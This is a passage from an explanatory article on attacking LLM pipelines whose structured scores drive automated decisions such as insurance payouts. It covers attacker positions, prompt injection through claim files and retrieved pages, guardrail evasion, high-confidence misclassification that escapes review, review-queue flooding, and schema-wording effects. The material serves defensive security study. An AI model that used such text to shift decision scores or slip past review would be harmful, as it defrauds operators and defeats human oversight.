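# Security of LLM pipelines whose structured outputs become numbers that drive decisions

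## From a model's answer to an automated decision

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text one short piece, called a token, at a time. A chatbot shows that text to a person. Companies also build LLMs into ordinary software, where the model returns a score, a probability or an amount in a fixed format, and the software uses that number to approve, reject, rank, pay or trade. The security question is whether an outsider whose text reaches the model can shift the number enough to change what the software does.

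Some of these systems have low stakes. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) describes a comment filter on the author's own blog, in which a model estimates the probability that a comment is spam and an if-statement acts when the estimate exceeds 0.8. In other systems, the stakes are higher. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the talent marketplace Jack & Jill has a model score 6,000 candidates for each open role, then passes the top 2,000 to a second model for a closer look and drops the other 4,000 based on that one score.

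### One claim, step by step

A hypothetical insurer wants to pay small, unsuspicious claims within minutes. Its software sends each claim file to a language model, which returns a `fraud_risk` from 0 to 100 and an `estimated_loss` in dollars. The software pays the claim automatically if `fraud_risk` is below 30 and `estimated_loss` is at most 5,000. All other claims go to a human claims handler.

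A customer reports that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen floor. She writes a description and uploads a plumber's invoice. The insurer's database adds the policy and her past claims, a search step pulls repair prices from the web, and a contractor leaves a comment through the customer portal. The insurer wrote none of this text except the database records.

An adapter then builds the request. An adapter is any code or model that prepares the main model's input, writes its question or interprets its answer. This one joins the pieces into a single text and attaches the question and a schema, which declares the fields, types, ranges and options that the answer must have. It may also shorten long pieces or label each piece with its origin. Here the schema has two whole-number fields, with `fraud_risk` between 0 and 100.

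The model returns a structured output, meaning an answer in a fixed machine-readable form. The usual form is JSON, a plain notation for named fields and their values:

```
{"fraud_risk": 22, "estimated_loss": 3400}
```

A parser turns that string into two numbers that the program can compare, and the decision rule turns the numbers into an action:

```
if fraud_risk < 30 and estimated_loss <= 5000:
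    pay(claim)
else:
    send_to_handler(claim)
```

The pipeline is the whole path from the customer's description to the insurer's bank transfer, and the model is only one part of it.

The harm a model's error can do depends on what else the rule checks. In a customer-support example from TypeSafe AI, a startup that sells models for this kind of work, the model only estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund. Application code then checks eligibility and applies the refund limit, as AI Engineer describes it. A wrong estimate can therefore trigger a refund only for a customer who qualifies for one, and only up to the limit. The invented insurer's design is weaker because both conditions in its rule use numbers from the model, so text that changes both numbers changes the payment.

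This pipeline lacks one safeguard that a chatbot has, a person reading the answer. When hidden instructions take over a chatbot's answer, that person may notice that the reply has changed the subject or started recommending a product. Nobody reads this pipeline's answers. If something in the claim file moves `fraud_risk` from 61 to 22, the answer keeps the same two fields and the same length, so even a reader would see an ordinary number. Because a bare integer cannot carry instructions, the fixed format does remove one danger that *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) points out, which is that free text can pass injected instructions on to other software.

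### Getting a number out of a model

By default, a language model answers in prose. *What is Jev?* (2026), on the explainer site Jevals, shows this with a support ticket about failed payouts. An ordinary prompt asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash which team should take the ticket and how frustrated the customer was, and the model returned a short bulleted list. The list is easy to read, but a program would still have to extract the answers from it.

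The simplest remedy is to ask for JSON in the prompt. An example in AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, the documentation for one of Amazon's models, puts a whole schema in the prompt and tells the model to return pure JSON. The schema has a field for step-by-step reasoning and a field for the answer, which must be one of five labels from "Not at all" to "Yes". A separate table then converts the labels to numbers, starting with 0 for "Not at all" and 1 for "Not generally". The number that the software uses therefore comes from this table, which is an adapter, and never appears in the model's answer. Because the prompt only requests the format, the model still generates free text and may add a remark, leave out a field or produce a sixth label. The developer has to decide what the program does then. Retrying is fairly harmless, but filling in a default of 0 for a missing `fraud_risk` would make the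 program pay the claim.

Constrained decoding enforces the format. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero, then picks from the rest. Where the value of `fraud_risk` must begin, for example, it can pick a digit but not a word. This guarantees a well-formed answer but not an accurate one, since 22 and 61 both fit the schema.

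A typed decision model returns probabilities instead of generating text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines an interface in which the caller supplies a state, which is the text or data describing the case, and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options. The model returns a probability distribution over exactly those options for each question, and it evaluates each question independently of its answers to the others. Older text classifiers also returned probabilities, but usually over labels fixed at training time, while here the caller can declare new options with every request. Downstream code is supposed to compare the probabilities with a threshold, rank by them, or hand the case to someone else when they are too even.

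### Jev

The best-known typed decision model is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026. The company's developer documentation, *Introduction*, lists three types of question. The ticket about failed payouts that Jevals recorded has an example of each.

A Noul question is a yes/no question whose answer is the probability of yes. Jev gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply the same day and 0.07 that she was asking for a refund.

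A Choice question picks one of the listed options and gives a probability for each. Of four teams, Jev put 0.97 on billing. A Choice answer also carries a confidence value, for which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, give the formula

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{n\,p_{\max} - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ the largest probability. With four options and 0.97 on one of them, this comes to 0.96; with four equally likely options it is 0. The formula contains nothing except the probabilities, so it measures how concentrated they are. If outside text pushes 0.97 onto the wrong team, the confidence is still 0.96.

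A Score question places the case on a rubric of 2 to 10 ordered levels. On a scale of calm (0), mildly annoyed (1), frustrated (2) and angry (3), Jev gave "frustrated" a weight of 0.66 and returned a weighted average of 2.34.

None of these is an open-ended amount of money. An insurer that moved its pipeline to Jev could compute `fraud_risk` by multiplying the probability from a Noul question by 100. For `estimated_loss`, it would have to either offer loss ranges as options or ask whether the loss exceeds 5,000, and write adapter code to match.

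*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch post by TypeSafe AI's founder, claims that this design returns answers within 70 to 500 milliseconds, never produces type errors, gives calibrated probabilities, and "can't" hallucinate. These vendor claims are not equally solid. The interface does rule out type errors if it works as described. The hallucination claim is true in a narrow sense, since a model that writes no text cannot make up a citation, but the model can still assign a probability of 0.95 to something false. Jev can misclassify and fall victim to adversarial attacks, as Tom's Hardware notes in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*.

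Calibration matters most here because a decision rule uses the probability as given. A model is calibrated if the answers it assigns 80% are right about 80% of the time. A group at the University of Bonn ran Jev on 37 public datasets, with 346,009 requests, and reports in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) that its Choice probabilities are well calibrated. This is good independent support for part of the claim, but it does not carry over to every use. *Jev-IDS* (2026), which applies the model to detecting network intrusions, warns that a typed probability is not automatically calibrated and that each task needs its own check. Calibration is also an average over tested cases, so it gives no assurance about a case whose text an adversary wrote with the threshold in mind.

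Outsiders still know little about Jev, because TypeSafe AI has published neither the architecture nor the training data. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026 and found clear gains in speed and cost, but no sign that the typed answer format by itself gives more accurate answers than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. In one of the reviewed studies, 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers sent Jev identical input again, so its output is not perfectly repeatable.

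Competitors followed within weeks. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October 2026 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). The service runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model, and its developer guide, *Decisions*, describes much the same tasks: checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. Understanding AI also names Cloudflare and Amazon among the companies with models of this basic design. Even so, most of the attack studies on typed models concern Jev, usually version 1.13.

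### What an attacker controls and what he sees

An attacker of the claims pipeline could be in any of five positions.

| What the attacker controls | In the claims pipeline | Who might have that control |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed text | The description of the damage, the uploaded invoice | The claimant |
| Retrieved evidence | A web page with repair prices that the search step pulls in | Whoever publishes or edits the page |
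| Comments from third parties | A contractor's note added to the file | Anyone with access to the portal |
| The schema | Field names, descriptions, ranges and options | A supplier of shared templates, an intruder, an insider |
| An adapter | The step that shortens the file or converts the answer into dollars | The same people, or the operator of an outside service |

An attacker in any of the first three positions doesn't need to break in, because the insurer asks for the text. Li and colleagues also assume an attacker who can write an email, a document, a web page or a user message but cannot alter the question, its criteria or the thresholds. Wang and colleagues restrict the attacker further. They divide the state into the record of the case, entries from authorised sources and entries from everybody else. Their attacker can write only entries in the third group, with at most ten comments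 of up to 400 characters each. Control over the schema or an adapter is harder to get but more useful to the attacker, because one change there affects every claim that passes through it.

An attacker can practise more effectively when he sees more of the system's output. A claimant normally learns only whether the insurer paid each claim, and filing many odd claims attracts attention. If the insurer also displays the score, a claimant who sees 34 knows she is close to the cutoff and can check whether the next version of her text lowers the score. Wang and colleagues give their attacker this kind of access, with up to 100 queries per case and the probabilities visible each time.

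Hiding the score may not help much when anyone can buy access to the same model. Li and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only the final decision, one who also knows the questions, and one who buys his own access and optimises his text offline. They assume that attackers will realistically know the questions, because TypeSafe AI publishes a recommended set that developers are likely to copy. Access costs $0.042 per million input tokens, which an attacker can easily afford. If an insurer writes its own questions and keeps them private, the attacker's offline tests will match the real system less closely, though how much less would depend on how well he guesses the questions.

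### Injection, guardrails and success rates

Prompt injection means placing instructions in data so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. An example would be a line in the plumber's invoice that tells the model to report a low risk. An invoice with an inflated price is not prompt injection, because it contains false information but no instructions.

A guardrail is a general filter that checks inputs or outputs for harmful content or injected instructions. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, which Li and colleagues tested alongside Jev, are small models trained to do this, and each assigns a single label to a text. TypeSafe AI publishes a recipe for using Jev as a guardrail, with four yes/no questions about kinds of harm and one severity score. In the strict version, code sends a message to review when the probability for any of the four questions reaches 0.35 and normally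 blocks it at 0.70. A guardrail built this way is itself a pipeline in which a number drives a decision, so an attacker can try to change that number too.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that reach the attacker's goal, but the goal differs between studies. Li and colleagues count a success when the system blocks a malicious case without the attacker's text but lets it pass with that text. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, count a success only when Jev selects the particular action the attacker wanted, so a large shift in probability is not enough on its own. Wang and colleagues count any wrong decision, provided that the model decided the case correctly before the attack.

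The denominator matters as much as the goal. Suppose that the invented insurer receives 100 fraudulent claims and, without an attack, its pipeline pays 20 and sends 80 to a handler. The fraudsters then add text to all 100, and the pipeline pays 8 of those 80 as well as the original 20. Li and colleagues' method gives an attack success rate of 8 out of 80, or 10%. Dividing by all the fraudulent claims instead gives 8%, and the insurer pays 28% of them in total.

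Li and colleagues single out attacks that move a case toward approval while the model still reports high confidence, because a firm that sends only doubtful answers to human reviewers would never check these cases. An attacker may also want something other than a payment. Li and colleagues describe an attack on the reviewers, in which somebody pushes ordinary cases into the review queue until the staff have little attention left for the bad ones. At the insurer, that attacker would try to make honest claims score above 30, and no single decision in the log would look like theft.

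## A valid value is not a correct value

Constrained decoding doesn't make a well-formed answer correct, and the way it enforces the schema can even hide signs that the answer is wrong.

### How the decoder enforces a schema

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at step $t$, and let $V_t$ be the set of tokens that can still lead to an answer the schema allows. The decoder replaces the model's probabilities with

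$$q_t(v) = \begin{cases} p_t(v)/Z_t & \text{if } v \in V_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where} \quad Z_t = \sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)$$

Masking sets the probabilities of disallowed tokens to zero. Dividing the remaining probabilities by $Z_t$ renormalises them, so they add up to 1 again. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls $Z_t$ the feasible mass. It is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens before masking, and when it is small, renormalising changes the distribution a great deal.

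Suppose that the insurer asks for a suspicion score from 0 to 10 on a claim file that contains almost no evidence. The probabilities for the next token might look like this:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a sentence such as "I cannot tell" | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Any other allowed number | 0.01 | 0.07 |

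The feasible mass, the total probability the model assigned to allowed outputs, is 0.15. The other 0.85 was on declining to give a number. A decoder that picks the most probable allowed token returns 2, and the insurer's program receives that value without the probabilities.

Masking also works one token at a time, which can distort a number that takes more than one token. Suppose each digit is a token and the model answers as if the scale ran to 100 instead of 10. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to a first digit of 1 and 0.2 to a first digit of 2, and the schema allows both. After a 1, it assigns 0.90 to a 5 (making 15), 0.06 to a 0 and 0.04 to ending the number there. The decoder masks the 5 because 15 is out of range, and renormalising raises the probability of the 0 from 0.06 to 0.60. The most probable answer is now 10, the highest possible suspicion score, although before masking it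 was 15 out of 100.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general point that masking at every step is not the same as taking the model's distribution over whole answers and keeping only the valid ones. If the model in this example ends the number after a 2 with probability 0.9, the whole-answer method would give 2 a probability of 0.69 and 10 only 0.18.

The same paper proves that every output that reaches its end marker obeys the grammar, but some outputs never reach it. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* warns that an answer may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit. Services also enforce only part of the schema language. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numerical limits such as `minimum` and `maximum` as unsupported, so a developer who wants a score from 0 to 10 has to list all eleven values as options or check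 the range in code. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove such limits from the schema before sending it, so the decoder may not enforce a maximum that the developer declared.

### Why obeying the schema does not make the pipeline safe

The argument for relying on the schema has two premises:

1. The pipeline never acts on an output outside the schema.
2. Harm comes only from outputs outside the schema.

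A program can ensure that nearly all the values it uses are valid by stopping when it detects a refusal or a cut-off answer, but a valid value can still be wrong. In an example from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a user asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. Under constrained decoding, the model returned a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. Calendar software would accept the entry and book three hours.

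An attacker can therefore do harm entirely within the schema. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers which outputs the decoder can emit, but not which of them the model is likely to produce. If an attacker's text moves `fraud_risk` from 61 to 22, the mask doesn't block the change because the schema allows both values. The schema also influences which allowed value the model produces, because a field's name comes before its value.

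Tightening the range can make things worse. Suppose the insurer, to limit its losses, requires `estimated_loss` to be between 0 and 5,000. A claim for a $40,000 loss then has to produce a number of at most 5,000, so every claim meets the second condition for automatic payment. The limit belongs in the decision rule, where a larger estimate can send the claim to a handler.

### What the schema does remove

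Malformed answers cause harm, and schema enforcement deals with them well. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 hand-written tasks. Enforcement raised the share of answers that fit the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. On a receipt task, two models returned prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number, and enforcement raised their accuracy on that task from 0 to 100%. The smallest Llama model's average content accuracy across the tasks rose from 77.1% to 98.6% under one of the two decoders tested. The set of tasks is small, but the results show that enforcing a schema can improve an answer's content as well as its form.

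A narrow schema also keeps injected instructions from reaching later components, because it leaves the answer so little freedom. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures this freedom by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. If each score from 0 to 10 is a single token, the choice among eleven gives about 3.5 bits. A free-text field of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, gives about 3,300 bits, enough for a command to another program or a different customer's bank details. An attacker who sees the score could still extract private information, but only a few bits per request.

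This protection disappears if a later component reads even one free-text field in the output. AWS's example schema has a field for step-by-step reasoning, so it would have this problem unless the program discarded the reasoning before passing the answer on.

### How missing evidence becomes a score

A model that writes free text can answer "I cannot tell from this file." A person can read that answer, and a parser that expects a number will fail on it, which stops the payment if the program halts when parsing fails. If the schema allows only numbers, the model has to return one, such as 2, even when it cannot tell, and the parser accepts it.

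Required fields cause a similar problem when the input lacks the information needed to fill them. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of another model service, advises developers to define a fallback for missing data, such as 0 for a dollar exposure that does not apply. At the insurer, a 0 in `estimated_loss` would count in favour of paying the claim, just like a default `fraud_risk` of 0.

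Safety refusals are a partial exception, because OpenAI makes them detectable by software. But an empty claim file is not a safety ground for refusal, so the insurer can't rely on refusals to catch one.

The remedy is to let the schema express "cannot determine". Anthropic's service supports `null`, lists of options and alternatives between types, which is enough to declare a field that may be either a number or empty:

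```
"fraud_risk": {"anyOf": [{"type": "integer"}, {"type": "null"}]}
```

The decision rule must then check for `null` before it compares anything. In JavaScript, `null < 30` is true, so a rule without this check would count a missing score as a low one. With a typed decision model such as Jev, a Choice question can include "cannot determine" as an option. A Noul question can't, so a probability near 0.5 could mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there isn't any.

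A theorem from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, helps explain why the option matters. They compare the probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ with and without masking, keeping the prompt and any preceding reasoning the same:

$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\geq\; P(Y^*)$$

Every $Z_t$ along the path to the correct answer is at most 1, so dividing by their product cannot lower that answer's probability. This holds only if the schema allows the correct answer. If the correct answer is "not stated in the file" and the schema allows only numbers, its probability drops to zero.

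The theorem also doesn't cover wrong answers that the schema allows, which can gain much more probability. In the example where the model used a scale of 100, masking raised the probability of 2 from 0.18 to 0.20 and the probability of 10 from 0.048 to 0.48.

How much a "cannot determine" option helps depends on whether the model uses it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a related skill by giving models requests for which none of the available functions was suitable. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in 46.0%. These figures show that models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. They don't show how much the option would help, because Verma did not compare schemas with and without it. At the insurer, every abstention also creates work for a claims handler, and an attacker could try to trigger abstentions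 to flood the review queue.

### How often valid answers are wrong

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested whether models can turn restaurant orders into objects that software could execute. Its benchmark, OrderBench, has 300 orders and a menu of seven items. It includes allergies, unavailable dishes and requests such as two vegan bowls, only one with avocado. Four models processed every order twice, once with a prompt that only asked for JSON and showed the schema, and once with the service enforcing the schema.

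An answer counted as fully correct only if the decision, items, quantities, changes and dietary constraints all matched the reference. An unsafe acceptance was an accepted order that should not have gone to the kitchen, such as one that conflicted with a stated allergy or contained something the restaurant doesn't sell. Each cell gives the result without enforcement, then with it.

| Model | Valid under the schema | Fully correct | Unsafe acceptance |
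|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |

Enforcement made the two smallest models, Llama and Gemma, safer. Their rates of unsafe acceptance fell by more than chance would readily explain, and Llama's fell by more than a third. But the share of orders that Llama correctly accepted, rejected or queried also fell, from 74.3% to 69.7%, and its gain in fully correct answers could be due to chance. Gemma's results show most clearly why validity should not be used as a measure of quality, since every answer fitted the schema but only 2% were right.

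The schema included "needs clarification" and "rejected for safety" as decisions, so every model could decline an order. Qwen3-30B-A3B still accepted an order for fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had ruled out dairy, and an order for a burger with pineapple, which was not an available topping.

But the strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, accepted none of the 300 orders unsafely with enforcement. Nearly a fifth of its answers contained some error, though the scoring is strict and counts leaving out a default size as a failure. Zero unsafe acceptances in 300 orders is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and these customers were not trying to trick the model. Li used synthetic orders, one prompt and one service, so the rates don't predict how a real restaurant's system would perform.

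Stronger models also return valid answers with wrong values when they extract facts from documents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 text records, each with a question and a schema, and compared every returned value with a reference. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.9% of cases and got 82.5% of the values right, but fewer than half of its answers were right in every field. In a separate test on meeting transcripts, one model made an error that would be easy to miss. It returned 25 to 35 as a product's target age, but the transcript gave 15 to 35.

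Singh and colleagues' table of text results shows that models with over 97% schema compliance got 17% to 25% of values wrong. Their summary gives the range as 17% to 31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the schema in only 85.8% of its answers and scored zero on the rest. Even the narrower range overstates the harmful errors, because the scoring requires an exact match and counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". The researchers also work for a company whose model is in the ranking.

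In the main test, the prompt included the schema, but nothing enforced it. Singh and colleagues also tried enforcing it on three models with 115 meeting transcripts, and the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. This small test suggests that enforcement would not have closed the gap between valid and correct answers.

### When enforcement hides failures

Ray's experiments concern much smaller models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, of the sort that might run on a phone. In the main comparison, three models answered 1,000 questions each on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Sorting the answers by what a program would have received gives the following picture:

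| Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid, so the program can notice | 38.5% | 0% |

Enforcement barely changed the number of usable correct answers, but it turned almost all the visible failures into wrong answers that passed validation. In a pipeline that sends invalid answers to a person, 38.5% of cases would have gone to review before enforcement and none after.

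Some of the invalid answers contained the right value in the wrong format. If a program had extracted these values, 19.7% of the answers would have been correct without enforcement, compared with 11.0% with it, so enforcement also seems to have made the models' answers worse. A calendar test isolates this effect, because Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid objects for all 200 requests in both modes. The model got 91.5% of them right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the duration was wrong, as in the meeting with Leo.

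Researchers disagree about how general this loss is. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding did at least as well as free decoding when the prompt and required format were the same. They attribute most earlier losses to comparisons between different prompts. That explanation doesn't obviously fit the calendar test, which required the same object in both modes. Verma also separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it, using 200 maths problems, and found that enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3.

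The theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because it holds the model's reasoning fixed, and a mask applied from the first token can change that reasoning. The serving software may also matter, since Ray found that SmolLM2, which became more accurate under enforcement in the main test, gave different results on two decoding engines. The studies don't establish a general loss of accuracy, but they show that some combinations of model and software lose a lot. An insurer would have to run its own claims through its system with and without enforcement to find out whether it has one of those combinations.

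A common compromise is to let the model reason in free text and enforce the schema only on the final answer. In a smaller test by Ray, with four models and 20 examples per type of task, this raised accuracy from 26.8%, when the schema allowed only the answer, to 40.7%. The schema doesn't constrain the reasoning, so the program should pass only the final fields to the next component.

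## How the wording of a schema steers the answer

A schema contains words as well as types and ranges, and those words influence which valid answer the model gives. The insurer could call its first field `fraud_risk`, `suspicion` or `f1`, and a parser would handle all three equally well. For the model they are different inputs. It writes from left to right, and each token depends on the text before it. After the opening brace, constrained decoding leaves only one possible continuation, the field's name (its key), so the key enters the text before the model picks a single digit. The model then draws the value from

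$$p(\text{value} \mid \text{input},\ \text{output so far},\ \text{key})$$

A new key can therefore change the distribution over numbers even when the claim file, the question and the allowed range stay the same.

### Field names and descriptions

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) measured this effect in seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models solved maths problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder Math500. They returned an object with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from `steps` to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show its reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with the short key, then with the long one.

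| Model | GSM8K | Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 → 79.4 | 34.2 → 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 → 89.1 | 39.4 → 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 → 69.8 | 41.8 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6 → 89.8 | 38.4 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 → 15.4 | 7.0 → 7.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 → 48.5 | 21.2 → 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 → 76.4 | 30.2 → 31.6 |

On GSM8K the long key helped five models and hurt two, and chance doesn't readily explain any of the seven changes. On Math500 chance doesn't readily explain the losses of the DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but it could explain the other changes. The direction of the effect can also depend on how the decoder picks tokens. For the results in the table, the decoder always picked the most probable token. When Le repeated GSM8K with random sampling, the DeepSeek model's gain of 6.4 percentage points became a loss of 13.4.

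Part of the damage may come from the model seeing one key name in its prompt and having to write another. The prompt contained a copy of the schema, and in the runs reported in the table, that copy kept the short key. With the long key in both places, Llama-3.2-3B rose to 68.5%, eight points above its result with the short key. But Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the mismatch than without it.

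Le also derives a condition under which a better key stays better once the decoder masks tokens. Masking can change a model's expected accuracy by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Here $D$ is the sum of $-\ln Z_t$ over the steps of an answer, averaged over the answers the model gives under the mask, and $Z_t$ is the feasible mass at step $t$. The better key is certain to stay ahead if its advantage without masking exceeds the sum of the two keys' bounds. This condition is demanding because a single step with a feasible mass of 0.9 already gives a bound of 23 percentage points. Le did not measure the feasible mass in these experiments, so the theory doesn't explain which models gained and which lost.

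The experiment shows that a key can change accuracy by ten points or more. But it used maths problems rather than risk scores, and a whole instruction as a field name, which few developers would use. It therefore doesn't show how far renaming `fraud_risk` to `suspicion` would move the insurer's scores.

A schema can also attach a description to each field. The model receives these descriptions, though developers may think of them as documentation for colleagues. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had GPT and Claude models sort 48 workplace messages into four categories with invented names, so that only the definitions explained the categories. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, always had the right definitions. Lin then added a schema that gave each category another category's definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% correct to 7.1%,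 far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the schema's wrong definitions must have guided most of its answers. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%. GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points, and GPT-5.4 lost none.

The figures are rough because they come from 48 messages, and mixing up all the definitions is a harsher test than leaving one description outdated. Still, if a developer corrects a definition in the prompt but forgets the copy in the schema, the old text may keep affecting the answers without triggering an error message.

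### Swapping the definitions of yes and no

The most direct test of whether a typed decision model follows names or definitions comes from Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*. They used 1,200 questions with two options each, 300 from each of four tasks: matching invoices to orders, deciding whether a person should review an AI agent's activity log, classifying security alerts, and deciding whether a customer needs a human agent. Every option has a short name and a definition. The researchers asked each question twice and changed only which definition belonged to which name, as in this example:

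| | Option named `no` | Option named `yes` |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairing | "No human attention is warranted." | "A human should inspect this run." |
| Swapped pairing | "A human should inspect this run." | "No human attention is warranted." |

The request states in full which name now goes with which definition, so a model that follows the definitions will choose the same definition after the swap and return the other name. Sun and colleagues count a flip when the chosen definition changes. As a control, they made the same swap with names that have no such meaning, such as 0 and 1, so that the swap only changes the order of the definitions.

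The tests covered Jev and two open models with a similar interface, Laya and Open-Jev. The Open-Jev results include another 600 questions with more generic definitions.

| Option names | Laya | Jev | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9% | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| false/true | 49.7% | 31.9% | 47.8% |
| negative/positive | 48.3% | 4.2% | 23.4% |
| 0/1 | 6.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| A/B | 6.0% | 1.7% | 26.0% |

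Repeating 300 identical requests changed at most 1.33% of Jev's decisions, so random variation is far too small to explain its result with yes/no. Open-Jev's numbers are harder to interpret because it was right only about 60% of the time before any swap. All three models returned a listed option every time, so the type-error rate was 0% and no type check would have caught a flip.

For Laya, the swap mostly reversed the model's ranking rather than just making it uncertain. Laya's AUC (area under the curve) with yes/no fell from 93.8% to 23.2%. AUC is the probability that a random case whose right answer is yes scores higher than a random case whose right answer is no, so a perfect ranking has an AUC of 100% and random scores give about 50%. After the swap, the case whose right answer was no scored higher in about three out of four such pairs.

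Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a threshold divides a ranking without reordering it. If the insurer's model gave two fraudulent claims scores of 10 and 20 and two honest claims scores of 70 and 80, paying every claim below 30 would get all four wrong. A threshold of 5 would send all four to a handler and a threshold of 90 would pay all four, so each would get two right, and no other threshold would do better.

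After the swap, Laya's ranking is mostly reversed, and its AUC of 0.232 limits what a new threshold could achieve. If a threshold catches a share $a$ of the yes cases and correctly rejects a share $b$ of the no cases, then at least a share $ab$ of all pairs of a yes case and a no case must be in the right order, so $ab \leq 0.232$. Balanced accuracy, the average of $a$ and $b$, can therefore be at most $(1 + 0.232)/2$, or 61.6%. Before the swap, Laya reached 87.2% with a threshold of 0.5. Reversing the decision rule would help more than changing the threshold, but it would fail as soon as somebody corrected the names.

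Jev lost most of its ability to rank, but its ranking did not reverse. Its AUC fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, and its balanced accuracy fell from 71.3% to 51.6%, which is close to guessing.

### Why the name wins

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026), a follow-up on open models, traces the effect to one expression in the code. It compares Laya with VON, another open model that accepts the same requests. Laya's code writes each option into the model's input as its name, a colon and its definition, while VON's code leaves out the name. After the names were removed from Laya's input, renaming the options no longer had any effect. Adding names to VON's input lowered its accuracy from 85.1% to 22.8% in cases where the names contradicted the definitions. Neither change altered the model's trained parameters.

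Azizi and colleagues also found the effect in ordinary language models that score each option's text, so it isn't limited to typed decision models. Jev's internals are closed, so nobody outside TypeSafe AI can check whether the effect has the same cause there.

Jev is much steadier when names and definitions agree. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) renamed or reordered options without creating a contradiction, for example by replacing "no" and "yes" with "false" and "true". Jev and two open models, Clef and Kev-27B, changed only 2% to 8% of their classifications of table rows, including any changes that would have occurred if the same request had been repeated. For a developer using Jev, the choice between sensible names therefore matters little, and the danger is a name that contradicts its definition.

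That can happen by accident. For example, the insurer might define the option `low_risk` as any claim under $5,000. After a wave of fraud, it rewrites the definition to exclude new customers but keeps the name. A model that relies on the name may still mark a new customer's $800 claim as `low_risk`.

Reviewing only low-confidence answers may not reveal the mistake. When names and definitions disagreed, the models that Azizi and colleagues tested tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to correct ones.

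### Who can edit the schema

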